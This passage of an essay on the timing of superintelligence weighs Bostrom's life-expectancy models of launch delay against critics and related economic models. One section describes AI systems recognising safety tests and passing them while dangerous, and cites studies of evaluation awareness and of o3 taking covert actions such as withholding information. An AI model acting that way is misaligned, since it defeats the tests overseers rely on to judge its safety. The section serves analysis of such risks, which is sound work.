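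Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse old age with the hardships that now come with it. Many people see little appeal in a ninetieth year spent in pain, alone and dependent on others, but that doesn't show that the year would be worth little to someone with a young body and living friends. He adds that old people often value their remaining time highly even now. Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep the time. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

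This is good evidence against the view that extra years of life stop adding value at seventy. It is much weaker evidence that a 900th year would be worth as much as a 30th, since none of the patients were offered centuries of life. Bostrom's reply doesn't rule out a more moderate view, on which each extra year adds somewhat less than the one before, and he builds a version of it into his later models.

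### What people want besides a long life

A count of healthy years leaves out much of what people care about, including their families. A grandfather might accept a later launch for his grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the online discussion of the paper that people also want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He agreed that people want the world not to end, but said this belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

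That last answer is a large concession. Love for living relatives can be a reason for either speed or delay, but the wish that humanity should continue isn't cancelled by an opposite wish, because hardly anyone wants humanity to end after their own death. People alive now have this wish, so someone who counts only the living, but counts what they want as well as how long and how well they live, would have to include it.

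It is less clear how much weight future people should get. Another critic in the discussion argued that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries, and that any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom countered that governments spend far more on present comforts than on either problem and leave large debts to their successors. Both are right, since a person can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

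The survey evidence is mixed too. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber found that, without prompting, most people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed most of humanity. Among those told to imagine that survivors would go on to a very long and good future, most did regard extinction as uniquely bad. How bad people consider extinction seems to depend heavily on whether they are thinking about the future it would prevent.

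The same critic also applied the argument to earlier generations, saying it implies that they should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. The simple model doesn't quite imply this, since it rejects any gamble with less than a 3 percent chance of success. But if a medieval king had had an elixir with a 4 percent chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years of life and a 96 percent chance of killing them all, then according to the model he should have used it. People alive today can see what is wrong with that conclusion, because if he had used it, they would very probably never have been born.

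### An average that hides who dies

A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The commenter argued that almost everybody would find the second deal monstrous, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. The commenter concluded that the first deal must be at least as monstrous.

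Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the statistics match. A lottery would also leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which bothers people who care about equal outcomes.

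His distinction explains part of the horror at the second deal, which involves deliberate killing. But it helps a developer less than it might seem to. A company that launches a system it believes has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone is knowingly imposing that risk on billions of people, not merely letting technology advance. A higher average lifespan doesn't by itself give the company permission to do that.

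### Who agreed to the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He rejects the reply that people would want the gamble if they understood their own interests better. He accepts some paternalism, but not the kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95 percent risk of death.

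Kulveit had made a related complaint that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient makes the final decision, and that someone else can still analyse the options to help them choose. He also expects the real decision about superintelligence to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but Häggström's requirement still applies, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even after correctly working out that the operation is worth the risk.

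Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. One defender of speed compared a government that halts AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Others replied that slowing research that might have led to a cure is a failure to help, and that the disease causes the harm. Most people think exposing somebody to death needs more justification than withholding a possible benefit, so lack of consent counts more heavily against a launch than against a delay. It is still a reason against a long delay, especially if those who will die during it have no say.

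A world vote would not fully protect the old, because most voters would be young or middle-aged, and in the example above they gain by waiting while the old lose. Bostrom sees a similar danger in leaving the decision to officials who are never very old or very sick. They might sensibly choose to wait for decades, and when that time was up, a new set of healthy officials would have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom's basic model does not lead to this repeated delay. If a year of safety work lowers the risk as planned, the recommended wait becomes a year shorter. One commenter had suspected that the models' recommendation would be to wait another three years every year.

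### Giving weight to both views

Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks of it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure which moral view is right gives each view seats in proportion to how plausible she finds it, then imagines the delegates bargaining over what to do. The obvious alternative is to multiply the value each view puts on an outcome by the probability that the view is correct. But then the impersonal view wins almost automatically, because even 1 percent of 10²³ lives is far more than eight billion. One commenter who wants faster progress rejects the impersonal view because it makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing.

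Bargaining works better because the two sides care most about different things. Delegates for the impersonal view want a low risk at launch and hardly mind when it happens, while delegates for people alive today care about the date because people are dying during the wait. Both could accept a longer wait if governments spent heavily on ordinary medicine and ageing research during it.

A decision-maker could also ask how much life expectancy people would give up for later generations. Another commenter suggested a tenth. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent of its value each year, life expectancy is highest if launch comes after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy allows a wait of nearly 22 years and cuts the risk at launch to about 16 percent. With these numbers, a fairly small concern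 for future people is enough to more than double the wait.

The two views sometimes agree. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, so someone who counts only the living should keep waiting roughly as long as another year cuts the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. That threshold is somewhat lower if a launch might fail or the cures would be incomplete. On the impersonal view, the threshold is McAleese's 0.08 points. Both views therefore favor waiting if a year of safety work removes 2 points of risk, and launching if it removes only 0.05. They disagree when the gain is between 0.08 and 0.8 points a year, and a decision-maker who takes both seriously might stop waiting once the gain falls to somewhere in that range, perhaps 0.3.

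## Calculating how long to wait

People who agree on whose interests count still need a way to work out how many years to wait. Bostrom offers the most developed attempt, a series of formulas that start very simply and become more realistic at each stage. They include only people alive today and assume that a failed launch kills everyone at once. The waits and risks below are calculated from those formulas.

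### Launch now or never

The simplest version is the choice between launching today and never launching, with its 1,400 years of life against 40. The 40 years are roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 come from dividing 1 by the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.0007. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

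(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, which is the 97 percent threshold.

This result leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose the risk today is 96 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Never launching gives people 40 more years on average, launching today gives them 56, and launching after fifteen and a half years gives them 785. Launching today is therefore better than never launching, but far worse than waiting.

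The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told a commenter he had picked somewhat arbitrarily. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it added the full 1,400 but only a tenth of humanity ever got the treatment, the threshold would be 77 percent.

Another commenter objected that a bad launch could do worse than kill people, for example by leaving most of them in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch left everyone with 1,400 years of life, each half as bad as an ordinary year is good, the threshold would fall to 65 percent. Bostrom's later models also omit outcomes worse than death.

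### Letting the risk fall

Now suppose that a decision-maker can launch on any date, and that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. (Real progress would probably be uneven.) If the catastrophe probability today is *p*₀, then after *t* years it is

*p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*),

where *r* measures the speed of safety progress. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an *r* of 0.105. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch the rate drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. Life expectancy for a launch at time *t* is then

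*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years after it, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance of surviving it.

Life expectancy is highest when a little more waiting gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when

*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*).

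On the left is the gain, which is the fall in risk plus a tiny amount for the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. On the right is the loss. It counts the people who die while waiting, but only to the extent that they would have survived the launch. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is now. The starting risk *p*₀ doesn't appear in the formula, so lowering today's risk makes the best launch date earlier without changing the risk at which to launch.

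If the risk from a launch starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, it drops by 5 percentage points in the first year. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, but an immediate launch would have killed half of them anyway, so the loss from waiting is 1.25 points and the delay is worthwhile. After ten years the risk is down to 17 percent, and another year would remove only 1.7 points while losing 2.1. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is 19 percent, after about 9.4 years.

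| Years waited | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see it and surviving it | Average remaining life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 | 69% | 10% | 62% | 876 |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 |
| 40 | 37% | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

The exact launch date makes little difference to life expectancy. Launching after 5 years or after 15 lowers it by less than 4 percent compared with the best date, but the risk at launch is 30 percent after 5 years and 10 percent after 15. Someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live has little reason to prefer one of these dates to the other. Anyone who also cares about later generations, even slightly, has a strong reason to choose the later date. The commenter who suggested giving up a tenth of life expectancy for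 future people calculated that, with a starting risk of 20 percent, this would lengthen the best wait from eight months to 11 years.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The table below keeps the starting risk at 50 percent and changes only the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
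| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 7.5% | 24% | 9.6 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Fast safety progress removes most of the risk within a few years, so waiting longer gains little. When progress is slow, people die faster than the risk falls. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk but loses 1.25 points to deaths, so waiting does more harm than good from the start. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3 percent a year. With these death rates and a 50 percent starting risk, the longest wait that any steady rate of safety progress can justify is about 9.6 years.

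In the slow case, a launch at 1 percent progress carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. It comes out ahead in the model only because nearly everybody now alive would otherwise die of something else first. That should not reassure anyone, but it is a good reason to look for ways of speeding up the research.

Nobody has measured *r*, and people who are unsure of it should not simply average the best waits for the values they consider possible. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the yearly fall in risk is equally likely to be 1 percent, for which the best wait is zero, or 20 percent, for which it is 7.3 years. Waiting about six years gives the highest average life expectancy, while the midpoint is less than four. If risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting six years reduces life expectancy by only about 8 percent, from 700 years to 643. If it falls by 20 percent a year, the same wait raises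 life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,050.

The formula also assumes that enough research would eventually remove all the risk. If research could never remove 10 of the initial 50 percentage points, and the other 40 fell by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be about 8.3 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would be 27 percent instead of 19.

### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

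So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year of life now. Economists often give later benefits less weight, partly because of pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years away counts about half as much as a year of life now.

In this model, discounting future years makes people wait longer for superintelligence, although impatient people might be expected to want it sooner. Discounting reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33 and the ordinary 40 years to 18, so the first is worth less than twice as much as the second, rather than 35 times as much. The risk below which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the worked case, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3, and the risk at launch falls to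 15 percent.

It is doubtful that governments should discount people's lives like this. At 3 percent, a year of life two centuries from now counts for about 0.25 percent as much as a year today, so most of the promised 1,400 years count for almost nothing. Anyone persuaded to hurry by those centuries cannot also use this discount rate.

Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year of it is twice as good as a year of life now, the discounted prize rises from 33 to 65, and the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, with a 25 percent risk at launch. The effect is this large only because discounting had made the prize small. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.2. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait in the discounted case would still be 3.6 years, because people would want to improve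 their odds of getting there.

The calculations above also treat a gamble on a very long life as being as good as getting its average outcome for certain. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore adds risk aversion by making each additional year of life worth somewhat less than the one before. An early death then outweighs the gain of an extra century, so it makes sense to wait for better odds before launching. With discounting and doubled quality of life still included, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 and the risk at launch drops to 21 percent.

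Bostrom takes his level of risk aversion from health economics. A person with that level would risk death to double her remaining life if the chance of success were at least 60 percent, which still seems rather bold. Someone who required a 90 percent chance would want to wait about 12 years in the same case. The health studies covered ordinary lifespans, so it is hard to know whether they are a good guide to gambles over centuries.

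### Checking the death rate

The model's weakest input is its annual death rate of 2.5 percent, about three times the actual 0.76 percent (62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people). The difference comes from assuming that the rate never changes. At a constant rate, people average 40 more years of life only if 1 in 40 dies each year, starting now. In reality, most people die old, so few of those alive today will die in the next decade and many more will die in the 2060s and 2070s.

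Lowering the annual death rate in the worked case from 2.5 to 0.76 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and cuts the risk at launch to 6 percent. This overstates the wait because it assumes a constant death rate, at which the average person would live for another 130 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

A reasonable compromise is to start the annual death rate at 0.76 percent and let it grow by just under 4 percent a year, which brings the average remaining life back to 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 10 percent. This more realistic pattern of deaths adds more than five years to the basic result, a larger change than discounting makes, and Bostrom's tables do not include it.

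By contrast, a delay in delivering the cures hardly affects how long it is best to wait. If people kept dying at the old rate for ten years after a successful launch, the optimal wait in the basic model would change by about a month.

### Looking only at humanity's survival

Most earlier models took the impersonal view, Bostrom notes. One of them, which Binder published in 2021, ignores how long anybody lives and looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. If causes of extinction other than superintelligence have a yearly probability *h*, the chance that humanity lasts until time *t* and then survives the launch is

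e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)),

which is highest when the risk has fallen to

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

This rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly chance of human extinction instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. The chance of extinction is far smaller, so the best wait is much longer. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and the same starting risk of 50 percent falling by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years and the risk at launch is 0.9 percent. With McAleese's background risk of 0.08 percent, the best wait is 40 years.

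In the same world, launching after 9.4 years gives humanity an 81 percent chance of surviving, while launching after 38 years gives it a 95 percent chance. But on Bostrom's assumptions, the longer wait cuts the average remaining life of people now alive from 910 years to about 565, because most of them would die before the launch. A reader can roughly place her preferred date between these two by deciding how she would trade a 14-point increase in humanity's chance of survival against an average of about 345 years of life for each person alive today.

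The wait is short in this model only if the background risk is very high. Even at 1 percent a year, ten times the earlier figure, the wait is about 17 years. But giving up on superintelligence is never the best choice in this model. If other dangers stay above some minimum level forever, they will eventually kill everyone, so even a very risky launch is better than none.

Binder's rule implies that a government that fears for its own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it will launch once the risk from superintelligence falls to about 9 percent. If a new safety technique cuts the risk from 20 percent to 9, the government may launch sooner, at the same risk it would have accepted without the technique.

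### How much risk economic growth can justify

In the models so far, the main benefit of superintelligence is longer life. Economists have also asked how much danger is worth accepting for greater wealth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) studies when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could speed up economic growth but might also cause human extinction. In Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that raises growth and carries the same risk of extinction every year.

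A stripped-down version shows how such a calculation works. Let *g* be the growth that the AI produces each year, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the number of years' income that a year of life is worth. If the planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing that people end up with, the AI should stay on as long as

*g* > δ*v*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI produces growth of 8 percent a year at a risk of 1 percent, and that a year of life is worth five years' income (*v* = 5). Since 8 is more than 1 × 5, the planner switches the AI on. But people value safety more as they get richer, so *v* rises. When it reaches 8, the planner should switch the AI off.

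How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), the planner runs the AI for about 37 years. Income rises twentyfold, and the total risk of extinction is 31 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner runs it for five years, income rises by half, and the total risk is 5 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the planner would never switch the AI on in either case.

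Bostrom reports that Jones's results are just as sensitive to this assumption. It is hard to settle because no one has observed how much people value an income twenty times today's. Log utility is a common choice in economics, and Jones used it for the first of two models he presented in a 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a series of online economics talks. It implies that people would accept a surprisingly high risk of death for more money.

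Jones also finds, again in Bostrom's summary, that the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI lowers death rates as well. In the invented example, each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the last, so even infinite wealth can raise wellbeing by only a fifth, which justifies at most a 17 percent chance of extinction. If the same AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the limit would be 58 percent. So a strong case for accepting a large risk has to depend mainly on medicine. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life, but expects it to make people rich, should want it to be much safer before launch.

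Jones's planner chooses how long to run the AI, not how long to wait for a safer one. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, connects the two decisions by modelling safety progress during a pause. Houlden posted a correction in August 2025 because the original code had found a pause length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal for certain input values.

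### Limited, but not always short

The next table starts every model at a 50 percent risk and varies the speed of safety progress. The rows for better lives and risk aversion build on the discounting row.

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Basic model with a realistic, rising death rate | 7.5 years | 15 years | 5.4 years |
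| Basic model with 3% discounting | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Binder's model, 0.1% background risk | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |

If safety work can halve the risk each year, every model gives a wait of three to nine years, and the philosophical disagreements hardly matter. A government that expected such progress would have a solid case for a limited delay rather than an immediate launch.

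At 10 percent a year, the models that count only people alive today give waits of roughly 7 to 15 years. Some of these waits are longer than about a decade, the usual standard for a long delay, even though they come from the view that most favours speed. Binder's model gives a wait of 38 years.

The calculations are least useful when safety progress is slow. The recommended wait changes from zero to 29 years with an ordinary discount rate, back to zero if life after launch is twice as good, and to 170 years if only humanity's survival counts. The published figures are also least reliable in this case. Bostrom's main table gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but a commenter who rebuilt the model found that the correct figure is 31.4 years.

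The starting risk also matters most when progress is slow. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by 1 percent a year, raising the starting risk from 50 to 80 percent lengthens the wait from 29 years to 76, while a starting risk of 20 percent gives no wait. People who are confident that the delay should be short are therefore assuming that safety research is fairly quick, that the risk is already fairly low, or that life after launch would be so good that it isn't worth waiting for slow research.

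## Choosing when to spend the delay

The calculations above assume that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, but real research rarely progresses that evenly. Researchers can learn something about whether an AI system will deceive its operators from theory and from weaker systems, but they would probably learn much more from studying the system itself. If so, a month of delay reduces risk more at some stages than at others, and a decision-maker who can get only a year or two of delay should save it for when it reduces risk the most.

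### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between its creation and full deployment. Before AGI, researchers don't know which algorithms it will use, so he expects only moderate progress on safety. Once they have the real system, they can run it in confinement, raise its capabilities gradually while looking for failures, and get its help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades because researchers try the most promising ideas first.

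The table below starts from a 20 percent risk on the day AGI becomes available. The yearly rates are Bostrom's, though some of his scenarios use 10 percent for the slower years. The lengths are assumptions based on his rough descriptions.

| Stage after AGI exists | Yearly fall in risk | Length | Risk at the end | Risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 70% | 3 months | 14.8% | 1.7 points |
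| Following year | 25% | 1 year | 11.1% | 0.3 points |
| Slower years | 5% | 5 years | 8.6% | 0.04 points |
| Long tail | 2% | No end | 7.0% after ten more years | 0.01 points |

The earlier formula for the risk at which to launch, *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), now gives a different threshold at each stage because *r* changes. During the first months, continuing the pause is worthwhile while the risk is above 2 percent. The threshold rises to 8 percent in the following year, 32 percent in the slower years, and 54 percent in the long tail. Someone who starts at a risk of 20 percent should therefore pause for 15 months and launch at 11 percent. The best pause is three months for a starting risk of 5 percent and just over six years for 80 percent.

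Bostrom's own version adds discounting, better lives after launch and risk aversion, and the optimal pause still tends to be months or a few years. This result is fairly stable when he changes the death rate during the pause. Doubling the rate shortens the pause modestly. Cutting it to the level expected after a successful launch lengthens the pause, but not dramatically unless the discount rate is low.

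He also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI. Since safety work goes faster with the real system, it can make sense to hurry towards AGI and then stop, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios AGI would normally arrive in five years, but at some levels of risk the best course is to launch after only 1.3 years.

The next table compares reaching AGI in five years with having it today. The risk starts at 20 percent, falls by 5 percent a year before AGI, and then follows the stages above during a 15-month pause.

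| | AGI in five years | AGI today |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| Chance that a person lives to see the launch and survives it, at the model's 2.5% death rate | 78% | 86% |
| The same chance at the actual 0.76% death rate | 87% | 88% |
| Chance that humanity survives, with 0.1% a year of other extinction risk | 91% | 89% |

The case for hurrying looks strong at the death rate used in the model but very weak at the actual rate, which is the better guide over such a short period. The case also depends on hurrying not making the system more dangerous. At the actual death rate, one extra percentage point of risk at launch would make hurrying the worse choice. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, hurrying is the worse choice even without that extra risk.

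It is also less certain than the slogan suggests that the pause should be brief, because its best length depends mostly on how long the windfall is assumed to last. If progress of 25 percent a year lasted three years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 20 percent risk would double to two and a half years. On the impersonal view, with the same 0.1 percent background risk, the best pause is about 36 years, because even very slow progress is then worth waiting for. A late pause may still be better than an early one of the same length.

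### Letting tests decide

All these pauses have a length fixed in advance, as if the decision-maker knew the risk. In practice nobody will know it, and safety work can reveal how dangerous a system is as well as make it less dangerous. Bostrom therefore builds a model in which the risk on the day AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system whose current risk is *r* fails the test with probability *r*.

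At the first test, a system that started at 5 percent has a risk of 4 percent, so it has a 96 percent chance of passing. Averaged over all seven possibilities, the chance of passing is 60 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance that a system which passed is the one that started at 5 percent:

(1/7 × 0.96) / 0.60 = 22.9%.

Before the test it was one in seven, or 14.3 percent. The same calculation for every level gives this table.

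| Risk when AGI arrives | Risk at the first test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

The average risk was 40 percent before the result. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a fail raises it to 64. One pass is therefore weak evidence, and the two most dangerous possibilities still have a combined probability of more than 10 percent. A second pass, after another fifth of the risk has gone, brings the average down to 13 percent. Bostrom says tests like these can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

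After each result, the decision-maker compares launching now with waiting for more safety and more evidence. Bostrom solves this by computer, working backwards from the end of the period in steps of about two and a half weeks. The solution is a rule for whether to launch or wait, given any combination of date and belief. Under this rule, the decision-maker usually launches within a year or two unless the initial risk is high, in which case repeated failures delay the launch further.

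A simpler example shows why such a rule does better than a fixed date. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 2 percent risk or a 90 percent risk, and safety work lowers either risk by 25 percent a year. At the model's death rate, the best fixed date is about six years away, and the average person has a 79 percent chance of living to see the launch and surviving it. If a perfect test reveals which risk the system has, the safer system can launch immediately and the dangerous one should wait eight and a half years, which raises the average chance to 86 percent. Most of the improvement comes from launching the safer system about six years earlier.

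Bostrom finds much smaller gains, which he attributes partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive. With the stage lengths used above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, the second after nine months and the third after almost three years. Better tests would help more, and failures can also show researchers what to fix. But if a company has promised investors a March launch and will go ahead whatever the tests show, the results cannot improve the timing.

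### Systems that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system behaves dangerously while people are watching. Suppose the three riskiest systems in Bostrom's list recognise the test and always pass. A pass would then raise the average risk slightly, to 41 percent. A decision-maker unaware of the deception would believe the risk was 24 percent and might launch. A fail would lower the true average to 31 percent, because only the less dangerous systems fail.

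AI models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This showed that models could tell the difference when asked, but not that they used this ability to hide anything.

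In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the real worry. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to its task, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they found that models act covertly less often when they are aware they are being evaluated, so some of the improvement might come from the model recognising the tests. Companies have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, which are probably at least as good at spotting a test.

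A system's failure on a well-designed test is still a reason to delay, since few systems would have a motive to look more dangerous than they are. A pass should count for much less, unless researchers have separate evidence that the system couldn't tell it was being tested. Bostrom's rule relies on passes to justify an early launch, so allowing for systems that recognize tests mostly lengthens the pause.

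### Waiting for information

Economists have studied a similar problem with new technologies in general. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might be misused, while society learns about the danger over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should typically speed up. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage, even though the benefits would also be larger.

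Companies that don't bear all the damage they cause will not choose the best pace on their own. According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applying the same regulation to every industry would help but generally not be enough. This supports a slow rollout after launch as well as a pause before it. A slow rollout helps less if one system could do irreversible damage before most industries had begun to use it.

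People can also learn about a technology's harms by using it, and delay postpones that learning. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a chatbot whose faults a company can quickly correct, but a poor one for launching a superintelligence, because a failed launch might leave nobody alive to use what was learned.

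*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. A regulator faces a company that may know more than she does and is keener to take risks, perhaps because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. Both can learn by scaling up the technology, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

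One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator sets the cap where she would stop if she controlled the technology, and moves it as new information comes in. A company that knows no more than the regulator will advance no further than she would have. If the company stops short of the cap, it probably has bad news or sees an advantage in waiting for news. Society should be glad when even a company that is keen on risk wants to slow down. The cap therefore gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however keen on risk it is.

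Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can advance only through a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. A policy that also rewarded companies for advancing up to the cap could offer the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel the reward because it would encourage companies to keep advancing even after they found a problem.

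Like Bostrom's rule, a speed limit responds to evidence rather than a calendar, but it applies throughout development, not only at the end. Koh and Sanguanmoo also make nearly the opposite assumption from Bostrom about when safety work is productive. In an extension of their model, people can fix a harmful technology over time, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology advances. Bostrom assumes that safety work gets much easier for a while once AGI exists. Both could be true, since a powerful system may be easier to study in a laboratory than a weak one, while the damage it does after wide deployment may be harder to repair. But if Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption also holds inside the laboratory, the argument for hurrying towards AGI fails.

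### How a late pause can fail

A late pause requires people to recognise when to start it. AI abilities don't all arrive together, and a system might plan cyberattacks better than any human expert while still making mistakes that an office trainee would avoid. If a company intends to pause when its AI matches people at virtually all tasks, the dangerous abilities may already be in use. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual, without a single launch, but thinks the same trade-offs would still apply. Even if they do, a pause before launch needs a recognisable starting point.

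The system may also be dangerous before anyone releases it, although the model assumes that all the danger comes at launch. The windfall depends on people running the system and using it for research, which could give it access to valuable computers and influence over its successors. In the worked example, with the model's death rate, pausing through the first three months would still be worthwhile if this internal use carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month. Pausing for another year after that would not be worthwhile even at 0.25 percent per month. High internal risk is a reason to shorten the pause after AGI, but also to stop sooner, while the systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe from inside a laboratory.

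Competition may also be fiercest just as the pause is due to start, because superintelligence is then so close. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival could use the first three months of the windfall but not the year after that.

### The case for slowing earlier

These problems all favour taking at least part of the delay before AGI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds that a late pause cannot undo earlier harm, even if later research is more productive. Some preparations, such as training researchers, passing laws and agreeing on inspections, also take years however capable the systems are. A government that leaves all of this until AGI arrives may still be hiring staff during the most productive months of the pause.

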